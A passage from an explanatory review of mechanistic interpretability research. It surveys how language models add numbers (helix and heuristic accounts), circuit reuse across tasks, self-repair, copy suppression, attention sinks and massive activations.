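| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 74% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 25% | 67% | 0.25 |

The agents were clearly better at identifying what a network computes than how it computes it. The scores for roles overstate how well the agents did, because there were only five roles to choose from and always picking the most common one would have scored 44%.

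An agent can also identify the task without looking inside the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It identified 77% of the tasks, the same share as the structured agent using the same model. Yet it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network and worked only from the examples. Casper's image hint had caused the same problem.

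### What would blind success show about a language model?

If researchers or agents regularly succeeded at blind tests and confirmed the mechanisms with interventions, they would rule out one serious worry, that interpretability only finds what its users already expect. Their success would not show that a language model's abilities have compact mechanisms. A puzzle solver knows that the network does one thing and that someone wrote a rule for it. There may be no short rule to recover for much of what a language model does, such as judging whether a joke is funny.

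Khan and colleagues took a small step in this direction by applying their agent to a circuit in the language model Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent described eight of the circuit's ten components correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the best at identifying tasks in the small networks, but with it the agent got only one component right, because it often mistook signals that merely correlated with the answer for causes of it.

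In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test by hiding rules inside language models. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, to answer yes or no according to a random decision tree. A typical rule might be to say yes if oversight is low, logging is off and estimated risk is above 70. Each rule depended on one to four of the ten facts in the prompt. They then gave GPT-5.1 ten inputs with the model's answers, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had it propose a rule. They scored the proposed rule by how well it predicted the model's answers to other inputs.

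For models that had not learned to explain themselves, accuracy was 75.0% with the ten examples alone. The best tool, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, raised this to 79.7%. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not help. A simple program that did not use the model's internals scored 77.1% by taking a vote among decision trees that fitted the examples. However, it had an advantage because it was designed for rules that are decision trees, as this one was.

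Even the best tool helped little on the hardest rules. For rules with one relevant fact, the examples alone gave a score of 94%. For rules with four, they gave 57%, and the best tool raised this only to 61%. Always guessing the more common answer could score up to about 60%. GPT-5.1 could not design its own experiments, and an investigator that can might do better. But *Pando* was also an easy case in several ways, with short rules, clearly labelled facts and a model small enough to run every tool on.

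## Do the same algorithms turn up in pretrained language models?

Addition is the obvious test because, if the toy result carries over, language models should also add numbers as angles (Fourier multiplication). In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for this method in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, using all 10,000 problems a + b with a and b from 0 to 99. Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% of them right, GPT-J 80.5% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

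### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark first ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to the residual stream after the first layer. It had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers up to 99, one direction also grew roughly in proportion to the number. A point that circles while moving steadily along a line traces a helix, so they modelled the vector for a number a as

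$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right]^{\top} \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

where C is a fitted matrix. That makes nine functions of a, with four circles sharing one linear direction.

To find out whether the model uses this structure, they patched it in. For example, they could run GPT-J on 73 + 25, overwrite the vector at 73 with the fitted helix value for 41, and measure how far the logit for 66 rose. They compared the helix with the model's real vector for 41, with the nine directions in which the vectors vary most, and with a ninth-degree polynomial. These are the average rises at the best layer:

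| What they patched in | a + b | a divided by 5, rounded down | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real vector | 8.34 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Nine main directions | 6.13 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix restores 86% of the effect of the real vector and beats both baselines. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. But for integer division and multiplication, the helix does worse than the nine generic directions, so number vectors must contain something that the helix leaves out.

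In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices. This is a large gap, because the Pizza algorithm also starts with circles and ends with the angle of the sum. Their evidence therefore supports adding by angles in general better than it supports Clock in particular.

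The periods also help explain GPT-J's mistakes. Suppose the four waves count equally and the right answer scores 4. An answer that is off by 1 scores only 1.12, because the short waves are below their peaks there. An answer that is off by 10 scores 3.81, because only the wave of period 100 lowers its score. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was ten too low 46% of the time and ten too high 28% of the time. A dropped carry would also make an answer ten too low, but those errors were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more.

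### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, explain the same ability differently. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on all four basic operations, and concluded that the models rely on many neurons that each apply a narrow rule, rather than on a robust algorithm or memorized answers. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for instance, fires on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others fire when the first number is even, or when the result has a certain remainder or pattern of digits. Each neuron slightly raises the logit of the correct answer, and these increases add up.

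In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to keep the right answer's logit near the top. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of these neurons into types of heuristic. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems where that heuristic should apply, and by less on other problems. They also worked out which heuristics a given problem should trigger and disabled neurons from those heuristics. This lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons from unrelated heuristics.

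These experiments show that the neurons matter and roughly when. The experiments are weaker evidence against the model using an algorithm, because an algorithm's parts can look like heuristics when examined one at a time. In the modular addition network, a neuron at one frequency responds to a set of evenly spaced sums. Someone who studied only that neuron could reasonably call it a heuristic.

### One computation at two levels?

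*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp. Much of the disagreement disappears when researchers look at how the neurons work together. A neuron that fires for even results follows a wave of period 2, and one that fires for results ending in 7 follows a wave of period 10.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the same algorithms turn up in pretrained language models. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that make most of the layer's contribution to addition. Disabling them cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the directions that represent its period, and its neurons' outputs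 add up to a vector whose angle represents the sum modulo that period.

The period-2 group has two neurons, which respond differently to odd and even sums. Together they supply one wave, though each can be described on its own as a heuristic about parity. Disabling both moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity, as the Fourier account predicts.

This layer may also contain the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs can multiply two input-dependent quantities directly, because it takes two readings of the residual stream and multiplies them after passing one through a nonlinear function. The model reuses these neurons to work out months, weekdays and times of day, and on those tasks about 17 of the 28 took one reading from each input. On plain addition, though, every neuron's readings mixed the two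 numbers. The design makes angle addition easy, but nobody has shown that the neurons follow the trigonometric identities.

The two accounts still don't fully agree. A wave of period 100 that peaks at 165 also peaks at 265 and 365, whereas the neuron for results between 150 and 180 fires only in that range. Kantamneni and Tegmark could hardly have noticed the difference, because none of their sums exceeded 198, but Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 1,000.

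A later count suggests that both kinds of neuron are common. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, classified the neurons that Llama 3 8B uses for addition across equations, code and word problems. On equations, 596 neurons matched a rule about the result's remainder, 808 a rule about its digits and 387 a rule about its range. These groups overlap because one neuron can have several labels. Remainder rules and some digit rules translate directly into waves, but a rule about a single range needs something else, such as the linear component or a very long wave.

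For adding small numbers, the two accounts mostly describe the same computation at different levels. The heuristic account covers more neurons and operations, while the Fourier account explains why the rules come in groups and how each group produces an answer.

### Where the periods come from

The toy network's task wraps around, so it makes sense that the network learned waves. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so the waves in language models need another explanation.

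Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, traced these features to pretraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260, and trained the same design from scratch for comparison. The pretrained model reached 99.74% accuracy, and the model trained from scratch reached 94.44%. The Fourier spectra of the second model's embeddings and logits had no sharp peaks at short periods, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small, a smaller model, reached only 53.95% when trained from scratch. When Zhou and colleagues gave it frozen number embeddings from the pretrained model and trained everything else from scratch, it reached 100% in all five runs.

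The fine-tuned GPT-2-XL uses long waves to approximate the size of the answer and short waves to determine the exact number. Removing the long waves from the MLPs cut accuracy to 36% and produced errors of 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short waves from attention cut accuracy to 78%, with errors smaller than 6. So attention does much of the exact calculation in GPT-2-XL, whereas MLPs seem to do most of it in GPT-J. In Trott's terms, the two models are more alike functionally than positionally.

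Two years later, some of the same researchers revised this account in *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in text, presumably because round numbers are more common. A peak therefore doesn't show that a model can use the period. They tested this by training simple classifiers to predict a number's remainder from its embedding, scored from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). For remainders modulo 10, the classifier scored 85 on embeddings from a transformer with 300 million parameters. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a larger peak at period 10, but the classifier scored no better than chance on its embeddings.

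They then replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to the original frequencies. The transformer kept its peaks, but its score fell to chance. Giving each text the numbers from a different text lowered the score to 29. The usable structure therefore comes largely from the contexts in which numbers appear. These results are a reason for caution about evidence from Fourier peaks alone, but they do little to weaken the helix result or the analysis of the modular addition network, because both also rest on interventions.

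Fu and colleagues also showed that models can learn these periodic features without pretraining. They trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into groups of three. The model therefore has to compute each group of the answer as a sum modulo 1,000, plus any carry. These models learned periods 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number fitted into one token, what the model learned depended on the optimizer and the random seed, and remainders could not be read from it. This matches the result of Zhou and colleagues, whose model trained from scratch also failed to learn the features and also received every number as a single token.

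Researchers who studied a small network trained on single-token addition, the task Kantamneni and Tegmark gave their models, might well have concluded that language models don't use these waves. Studying modular addition pointed to the right idea partly because base-10 writing and ordinary text push language models toward a similar representation for other reasons.

### Longer numbers and newer models

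All the models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied treat a number below 100 as one token. Many newer models write numbers one digit at a time, which creates problems that did not arise in the modular addition network.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. In its last layer, the activations cluster by the digit the model is about to write and, within each cluster, by the carry from the columns to the right, which varies smoothly. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the amount passed to the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the correct carry is the whole-number part, 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this amount with some noise and makes off-by-one errors when the noise pushes the estimate across a whole number. The toy network that adds modulo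 113 has no columns or carries, so no one could have predicted this from its algorithm.

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, raise a more direct doubt about the helix. In both Gemma4-12B-it and Llama 3.1 8B, they found a small set of directions that control the answer, then kept only those that lined up best with Fourier waves. These recovered 84% of the full effect in Llama but only 23% in Gemma.

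Gemma also prepares its second digit in advance. When two answers shared a first digit, Juan and colleagues could swap the number stored in 13 of the directions without changing the digit the model was writing. In 78% of cases, the next digit then changed to match the swapped number. They took these measurements in layer 43 of 48, where the model is already preparing its output, so waves might matter more in earlier layers. Even so, the helix may be typical only of models that store each number as one token.

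### How much did the toy predict?

| | Modular addition network | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of numbers | Circles | Circles and a linear component |
| Periods | Differ from run to run | 2, 5, 10 and 100, with 20 and 50 also found in Llama |
| Location | One layer | Layers 9 to 27 in GPT-J, after the first layers encode the numbers |
| How the angles combine | Products of waves | Not established |
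| Accuracy | Nearly 100% | 77% to 98% |

The toy network supplied a correct hypothesis about representation. Without it, few researchers would have thought to look for circles in a model that adds 41 and 25. It did not predict the base-10 periods, the linear component, how the layers divide the work or how carries are handled, so researchers had to work these out by studying the language models themselves. The central step, which combines two angles into one, is still the least understood part of the process in large models, even though the toy explains it best.

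Addition is also about the most favourable task for finding such a match in a language model, because it has exact answers that researchers can check and it closely resembles the toy task. One partial match on addition is therefore weak evidence of how often the mechanisms of small algorithmic networks recur when language models do other tasks.

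## Does a language model have a separate circuit for each task?

Every useful part of the modular addition network belongs to its addition circuit, because addition is all the network does. Researchers who study one skill of a language model often collect prompts that need the skill, find the parts of the model that matter on those prompts, and call them the circuit for that task. This assumes that the parts serve only that task, but they may also do other things on text the researchers never tried.

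### How GPT-2 picks the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be Mary, the name that appears only once. On sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

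Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to chosen later parts and leaves its other connections alone. They found 26 heads that do most of the work:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Two induction heads provide the same information by another route.
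2. At the last word, "to", inhibition heads pick up this record and send the next heads a signal that steers their attention away from John.
3. Name mover heads, also at the last word, attend to the earlier names. Because of the signal they attend mostly to Mary, and they copy that name to the output.

A few other heads lower the score of the right name, or take over if researchers disable the name movers.

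The induction heads are already an example of reuse. When a token repeats, they normally raise the probability of the token that followed it last time, but here their output marks where John appeared.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with an average from similar sentences about unrelated people. The circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. They also used the explanation to predict correctly that the model would make more mistakes if an extra sentence mentioned Mary again, since both names would then be duplicates. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time in this case, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. However, the explanation leaves out the MLPs, and disabling all the MLPs after the first layer makes the model fail at the task.

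### A second task with mostly the same heads

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) first found the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model. They then gave that model a different task, naming the colour of an object described in the prompt. For example, given a description of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, the model has to name the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 (78%) mattered for both.

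In both tasks, the model first detects a repeated word ("John" or "pencil"), and at the end mover heads copy one of several candidates. In between, the model uses the repetition to steer the mover heads away from one word in the name task, while in the colour task three other heads use it to steer them towards one.

GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. Its three inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the correct one. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend only to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a fourth head, which lowers the score of any word it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

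That gain is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had given the heads information about which colours were wrong. The effect on the rest of the circuit is better evidence. When the researchers changed only the inhibition heads, accuracy rose to 81.5% and the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong words, as they do in the name task. So the two kinds of head seem to work as a unit that the model can use for more than names.

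*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) found similar sharing among tasks that are more alike. GPT-2 small uses several of the same heads to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. Removing one head that attends to the latest items in the sequence lowered performance by 42% to 45% on all three tasks. In Llama-2-7B, disabling the heads for continuing sequences also made the model fail on at least 98% of two-digit additions, compared with 33% when random sets of heads were disabled. This shows that addition depends on those heads, though they may not do any of the adding themselves.

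### Addition outside arithmetic

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in its Transformer Circuits Thread, traced individual features rather than whole heads. When the model adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the size of the sum while others work out its last digit. One of the last-digit features responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

Anthropic's researchers found many examples outside arithmetic where this feature is active. In one table of astronomical measurements, it was active where an observation began at minute 6 and the model had to predict that it would end at minute 45, because earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one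 for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998.

The result of an addition can also be an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also feed later features that lead to 27. Other features recognize the type of expression and seem to help the model use the sum as an intermediate step.

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B reuses its neurons for ordinary sums to calculate with months. To answer "what month is six months after August?", it treats August as 8, uses those neurons to compute 8 + 6 = 14, and then converts 14 to February. Someone who knew the modular addition network might have expected the model to add angles on a circle of twelve instead, because it represents the months as a circle.

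Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching activations between tasks. When they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction made it output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Goodfire, the company where some of the work took place, suggests in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that training favours reuse because a model has limited parameters. It acknowledges that the account is incomplete, since steering the answer required making the circles many times larger than normal.

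### Does overlap mean a shared algorithm?

Two tasks can depend on the same part of a model just because every task does. Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using six tasks, including addition, name completion and science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they selected the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effect on the answer. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of its examples.

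| Parts | Typical share of an example's selected parts that are in the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 89% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual neurons | 4% | 29.4 percentage points |

So circuits made of large parts are stable but barely specific to their task, while circuits made of neurons are specific but vary a great deal from one example to the next. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 large parts. Fourteen were MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Addition was a partial exception. Removing the large parts that were in its circuit but not in another task's eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

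The overlap between circuits also depends on the method used to find them. Two standard methods, applied to the same task, produced circuits that shared 23% of their combined large parts. One of those methods, applied to two different tasks, produced circuits that shared 56%.

These results make an overlap figure such as 78% weak evidence by itself. Merullo and colleagues' conclusion has more support than the figure alone, because they compared only attention heads, tested what the shared heads do, and pointed to a circuit for comparing years that shares almost no heads with the name circuit.

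### Small networks with several tasks

Researchers can study sharing more directly by giving a small network more than one task. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta and colleagues trained one-layer transformers, each on a single operation modulo 97. They then froze part of each network and reused it in a new network trained on another operation.

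An embedding learned for addition made subtraction easier to learn, and vice versa. Both operations can use a few of the same waves. Multiplication needs a different representation, and its embedding made the other two operations harder to learn, even when the new network was trained on 90% of the pairs. The layers after the embedding transferred well between addition and multiplication, but those from subtraction networks transferred badly, even to a new network learning subtraction. Since transfer can fail even when the task is the same, a failed transfer doesn't prove that two tasks need different algorithms.

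Training a network on several similar operations at once can speed up grokking. But in some of the mixtures Furuta and colleagues tried, the operations interfered with each other, and the network never found a good solution for all of them.

In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) reverse-engineered a network that adds six-digit numbers, copied its weights into a larger network, and trained that network on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger network learned to use the addition circuits for both operations. Training can therefore build on an existing circuit, but this experiment doesn't show how often a network would develop a shared circuit without having one copied in.

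### One task, several circuits

A circuit may also depend on how researchers phrase the task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the grammar, the subject matter or the number of items. They found a circuit for each variant and tested whether it also explained the model's answers on another variant of the same task. Across three models, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

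In one of the tasks, the prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with a question about one box. For Qwen2.5-7B, one circuit was found using questions about the first object listed. It preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right answer on such questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth object.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit with a good score can contain separate mechanisms for different tasks. They combined addition problems with box questions and searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 matches the full model. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Someone who treated the combined prompts as one task could not have told from the combined circuit's score that it contained two mechanisms.

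Small changes in wording sometimes change the circuit too. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that different sentence templates trigger different circuits when GPT-2 small matches verbs to their subjects. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that, in models that rate text, rewording the instructions changes a circuit about as much as using a different sample of examples does. Renaming the labels in the prompt, such as those that introduce each piece of text, reduced the overlap between circuits by another 10 to 25 percentage points.

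Two circuits can contain different connections and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied how common the words in its prompts were. The circuits found under one condition still worked well under the others, with transfer scores of 0.81 to 0.99. To check that the test could detect a real difference, the researchers trained six networks to copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorized one, depending on the first token. Transfer between those two routes was about zero. Networks with known mechanisms can show whether a method works, even if no language model contains the same mechanisms.

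Testing a circuit by itself on new prompts can also mislead. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes two variants of the name task that the published algorithm should fail on. The isolated circuit solved them anyway and did better than the full model, so it was no longer a good guide to what GPT-2 small does. Most of the circuit's heads still behaved almost exactly as before.

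A circuit found on a narrow set of prompts may be just one use of a more general part. The label "name mover" describes the prompts that Wang and colleagues chose better than it describes the heads, since similar heads in GPT-2 Medium also copy colours. Other features and circuits may share the same neurons through superposition but stay inactive on the prompts tested. Anthropic's researchers found the wider role of their addition feature by checking what activates it across a large and varied collection of text. It is sensible to run this test before naming any part after a task.

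### Fewer parts to explain

Reuse could also make language models easier to understand. Merullo and colleagues point out that if a model handled every task separately, a complete set of circuits would be no simpler than the model itself. If it combines a limited number of general parts, explaining one part helps explain many tasks. Li and Subramani likewise suggest that the shared parts deserve study in their own right.

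Understanding the shared addition step helped researchers locate Llama's mistakes in the months example. Feucht and colleagues took questions that Llama had answered wrongly, such as "what month is twenty months after October?", and copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition prompt. In 63% of these tests, the model then gave the correct sum, here 30 (10 + 20). In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

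Reuse saves researchers more work if a part does the same job each time and if they can easily explain when the model uses it. Anthropic's researchers can say what their feature contributes to a journal citation, but they don't know how the model detects that a citation calls for addition or how it selects the numbers to add. Neither question arises for the modular addition network, because it always adds the two numbers it is given.

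## What do pretrained language models contain that small algorithmic networks lack?

Ablations gave a clear picture of the modular addition network, but they can mislead in a language model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing GPT-2 small's three name mover heads changed the right name's lead over the wrong one in the name task by only 0.28 logits. The lead was originally 2.57 logits, and removing these heads should have eliminated most of it.

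### Self-repair

The lead survives because eight backup heads compensate, an effect researchers call self-repair. Removing the backups along with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers, which should make the total effect at least as large.

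The cause was a change in later layers. When McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. These responses were strongest when they removed a middle layer, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. This model was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the cause of backup heads when they first saw them in GPT-2 small.

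*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) also found self-repair when single heads were removed, on ordinary text and in several model families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

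Part of the repair is a by-product of layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and grow. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and the remaining contributions grow by 2%. The logit then falls to 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so normalization has restored 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough.

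No later part of the modular addition network could have responded to the ablations. Nanda and colleagues had left out layer normalization, and only fixed matrices come after the points where they removed frequencies (from the logits) and directions (from the neurons' output).

A more recent explanation is that most of the compensation was already present in the intact model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved those neurons step by step from their normal values to the values they take on the opposite statement. The contributions of later neurons and directions changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on would have done nothing at first and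 then jumped. Of the 81 later neurons and directions tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had opposed the main neurons in the intact model and opposed them less as the main neurons weakened.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalization. This is consistent with the 30% estimate, because they measured changes in selected parts on one task, while Rushing and Nanda measured the effect on the final logit across ordinary text.

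Researchers can find a backup head that is already active by studying the intact model, but Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to a head that does nothing. They therefore measure the effect of removing each head, once with the name movers present and once with them gone, and rank the heads by how much the effect increases. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. However, it requires researchers to know which main heads to remove first.

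Ablation is still useful for finding circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that circuit discovery only has to separate important parts from unimportant ones. Since repair is usually incomplete, the most important parts still stand out, but borderline parts are more likely to be misclassified.

### Heads that lower the right answer

In the modular addition network, every key frequency gives its highest score to the right answer. GPT-2 small has heads that look like mistakes because they consistently lower the right name's score in the name task.

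McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what one of them, head 7 in layer 10, does on ordinary text:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, they predict "love".
2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

This lowers the model's loss overall, because language models tend to repeat words too readily. In the name task, the right answer is a repeated word, so the same behaviour makes the right answer less likely. Someone who studied only the name task would misunderstand the head's purpose, and a search for parts that make the right answer more likely would miss the head.

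McDougall and colleagues tested their account by deleting everything the head does except copy suppression. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text. They called their account the most comprehensive description of any language model component at the time, but it leaves out almost a quarter of one head's effect, and they could not say exactly when or how strongly the head acts.

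Copy suppression also causes self-repair. When researchers remove the name movers, the suppressing heads have less of a prediction to suppress, so the right name's score partly recovers. The two suppressing heads account for 39% of the self-repair in this task. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) shows the same process in Pythia-410M, where copy suppression fell almost to zero as researchers removed ten retrieval heads one at a time.

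### Attention sinks and massive activations

A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. In language models, many heads put most of their attention on a token that means very little, called an attention sink, which is usually the first token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token of a typical prompt. The sink's vector often adds close to nothing, so a map of where a head attends is a poor guide to what it contributes.

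Sink tokens usually also carry massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, examined the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B on short sentences. The stream held about 40,000 numbers at a given layer. Their median size was 0.2, and the four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The massive activations always appeared in the same two of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

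They then changed those four numbers at the layer where they first appear:

| Change to the massive activations | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | 36.75% |
| Set to their average values | 68.94% |

The second ablation shows that these numbers carry almost no information about the input, although the first suggests that the information they carry is essential. They are constants that the rest of the model relies on. The choice of replacement value can therefore completely change the result of an ablation. Massive activations can also distort the results of methods that keep only the directions in which activations vary most, because a few dimensions can account for most of the variation without carrying any information about the text.

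*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two phenomena are connected. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers transform it in the same way in every prompt. This pushes it towards a direction that one or two early layers strongly amplify, producing a few huge values. Normalization then shrinks all the other values, so attention heads receive nearly the same vector whatever the first token was. Many heads learn to attend to this vector by default. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the amplification to a single input dimension of one MLP.

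Extreme activations and attention sinks can each occur without the other. The 2026 study trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and, in one of them, added a second normalization step after each block. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the share of attention heads that formed sinks barely changed (46.0% to 44.7%), and the model predicted text slightly better. Turning off weight decay raised the largest activation to 12,275. Weight decay therefore affects structure in language models as well as in toy networks, though here it limits a few extreme values rather than leaving a clean circuit.

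Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are also useful in themselves, because they stop information from different tokens blending together as it passes through many layers. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further if they removed the first token. Such blending is much less of a problem in a network with only one layer.

### Rare features and stored facts

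A single rule generates every answer in modular addition, but a language model has to store facts that no such rule produces. One example, from the prompts that McGrath and colleagues used, is that Honus Wagner played baseball. A complete explanation of the model would have to include this fact and a vast number of others.

Rare features are also hard to test. A feature that appears once in a million tokens would turn up about once in the million-token samples that Rushing and Nanda used for many of their models. Even the rule for massive activations has exceptions among rare tokens. Of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary, 31,887 produce a massive activation when they come first. The other 113 are mostly rare characters, whose embeddings seem to have hardly changed during training.

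Researchers mainly look for such features with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's output c as

$$c = e + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i v_i$$

Here the $v_i$ are features from the learned dictionary, the $\beta_i$ are their strengths, and k is usually below 500. The remainder, e, is what the dictionary doesn't explain. In the modular addition network, deleting the remainder lowered the loss, so it was unimportant. In a language model, e may contain real features that were too rare for the dictionary to learn, so it isn't safe to treat it as noise.

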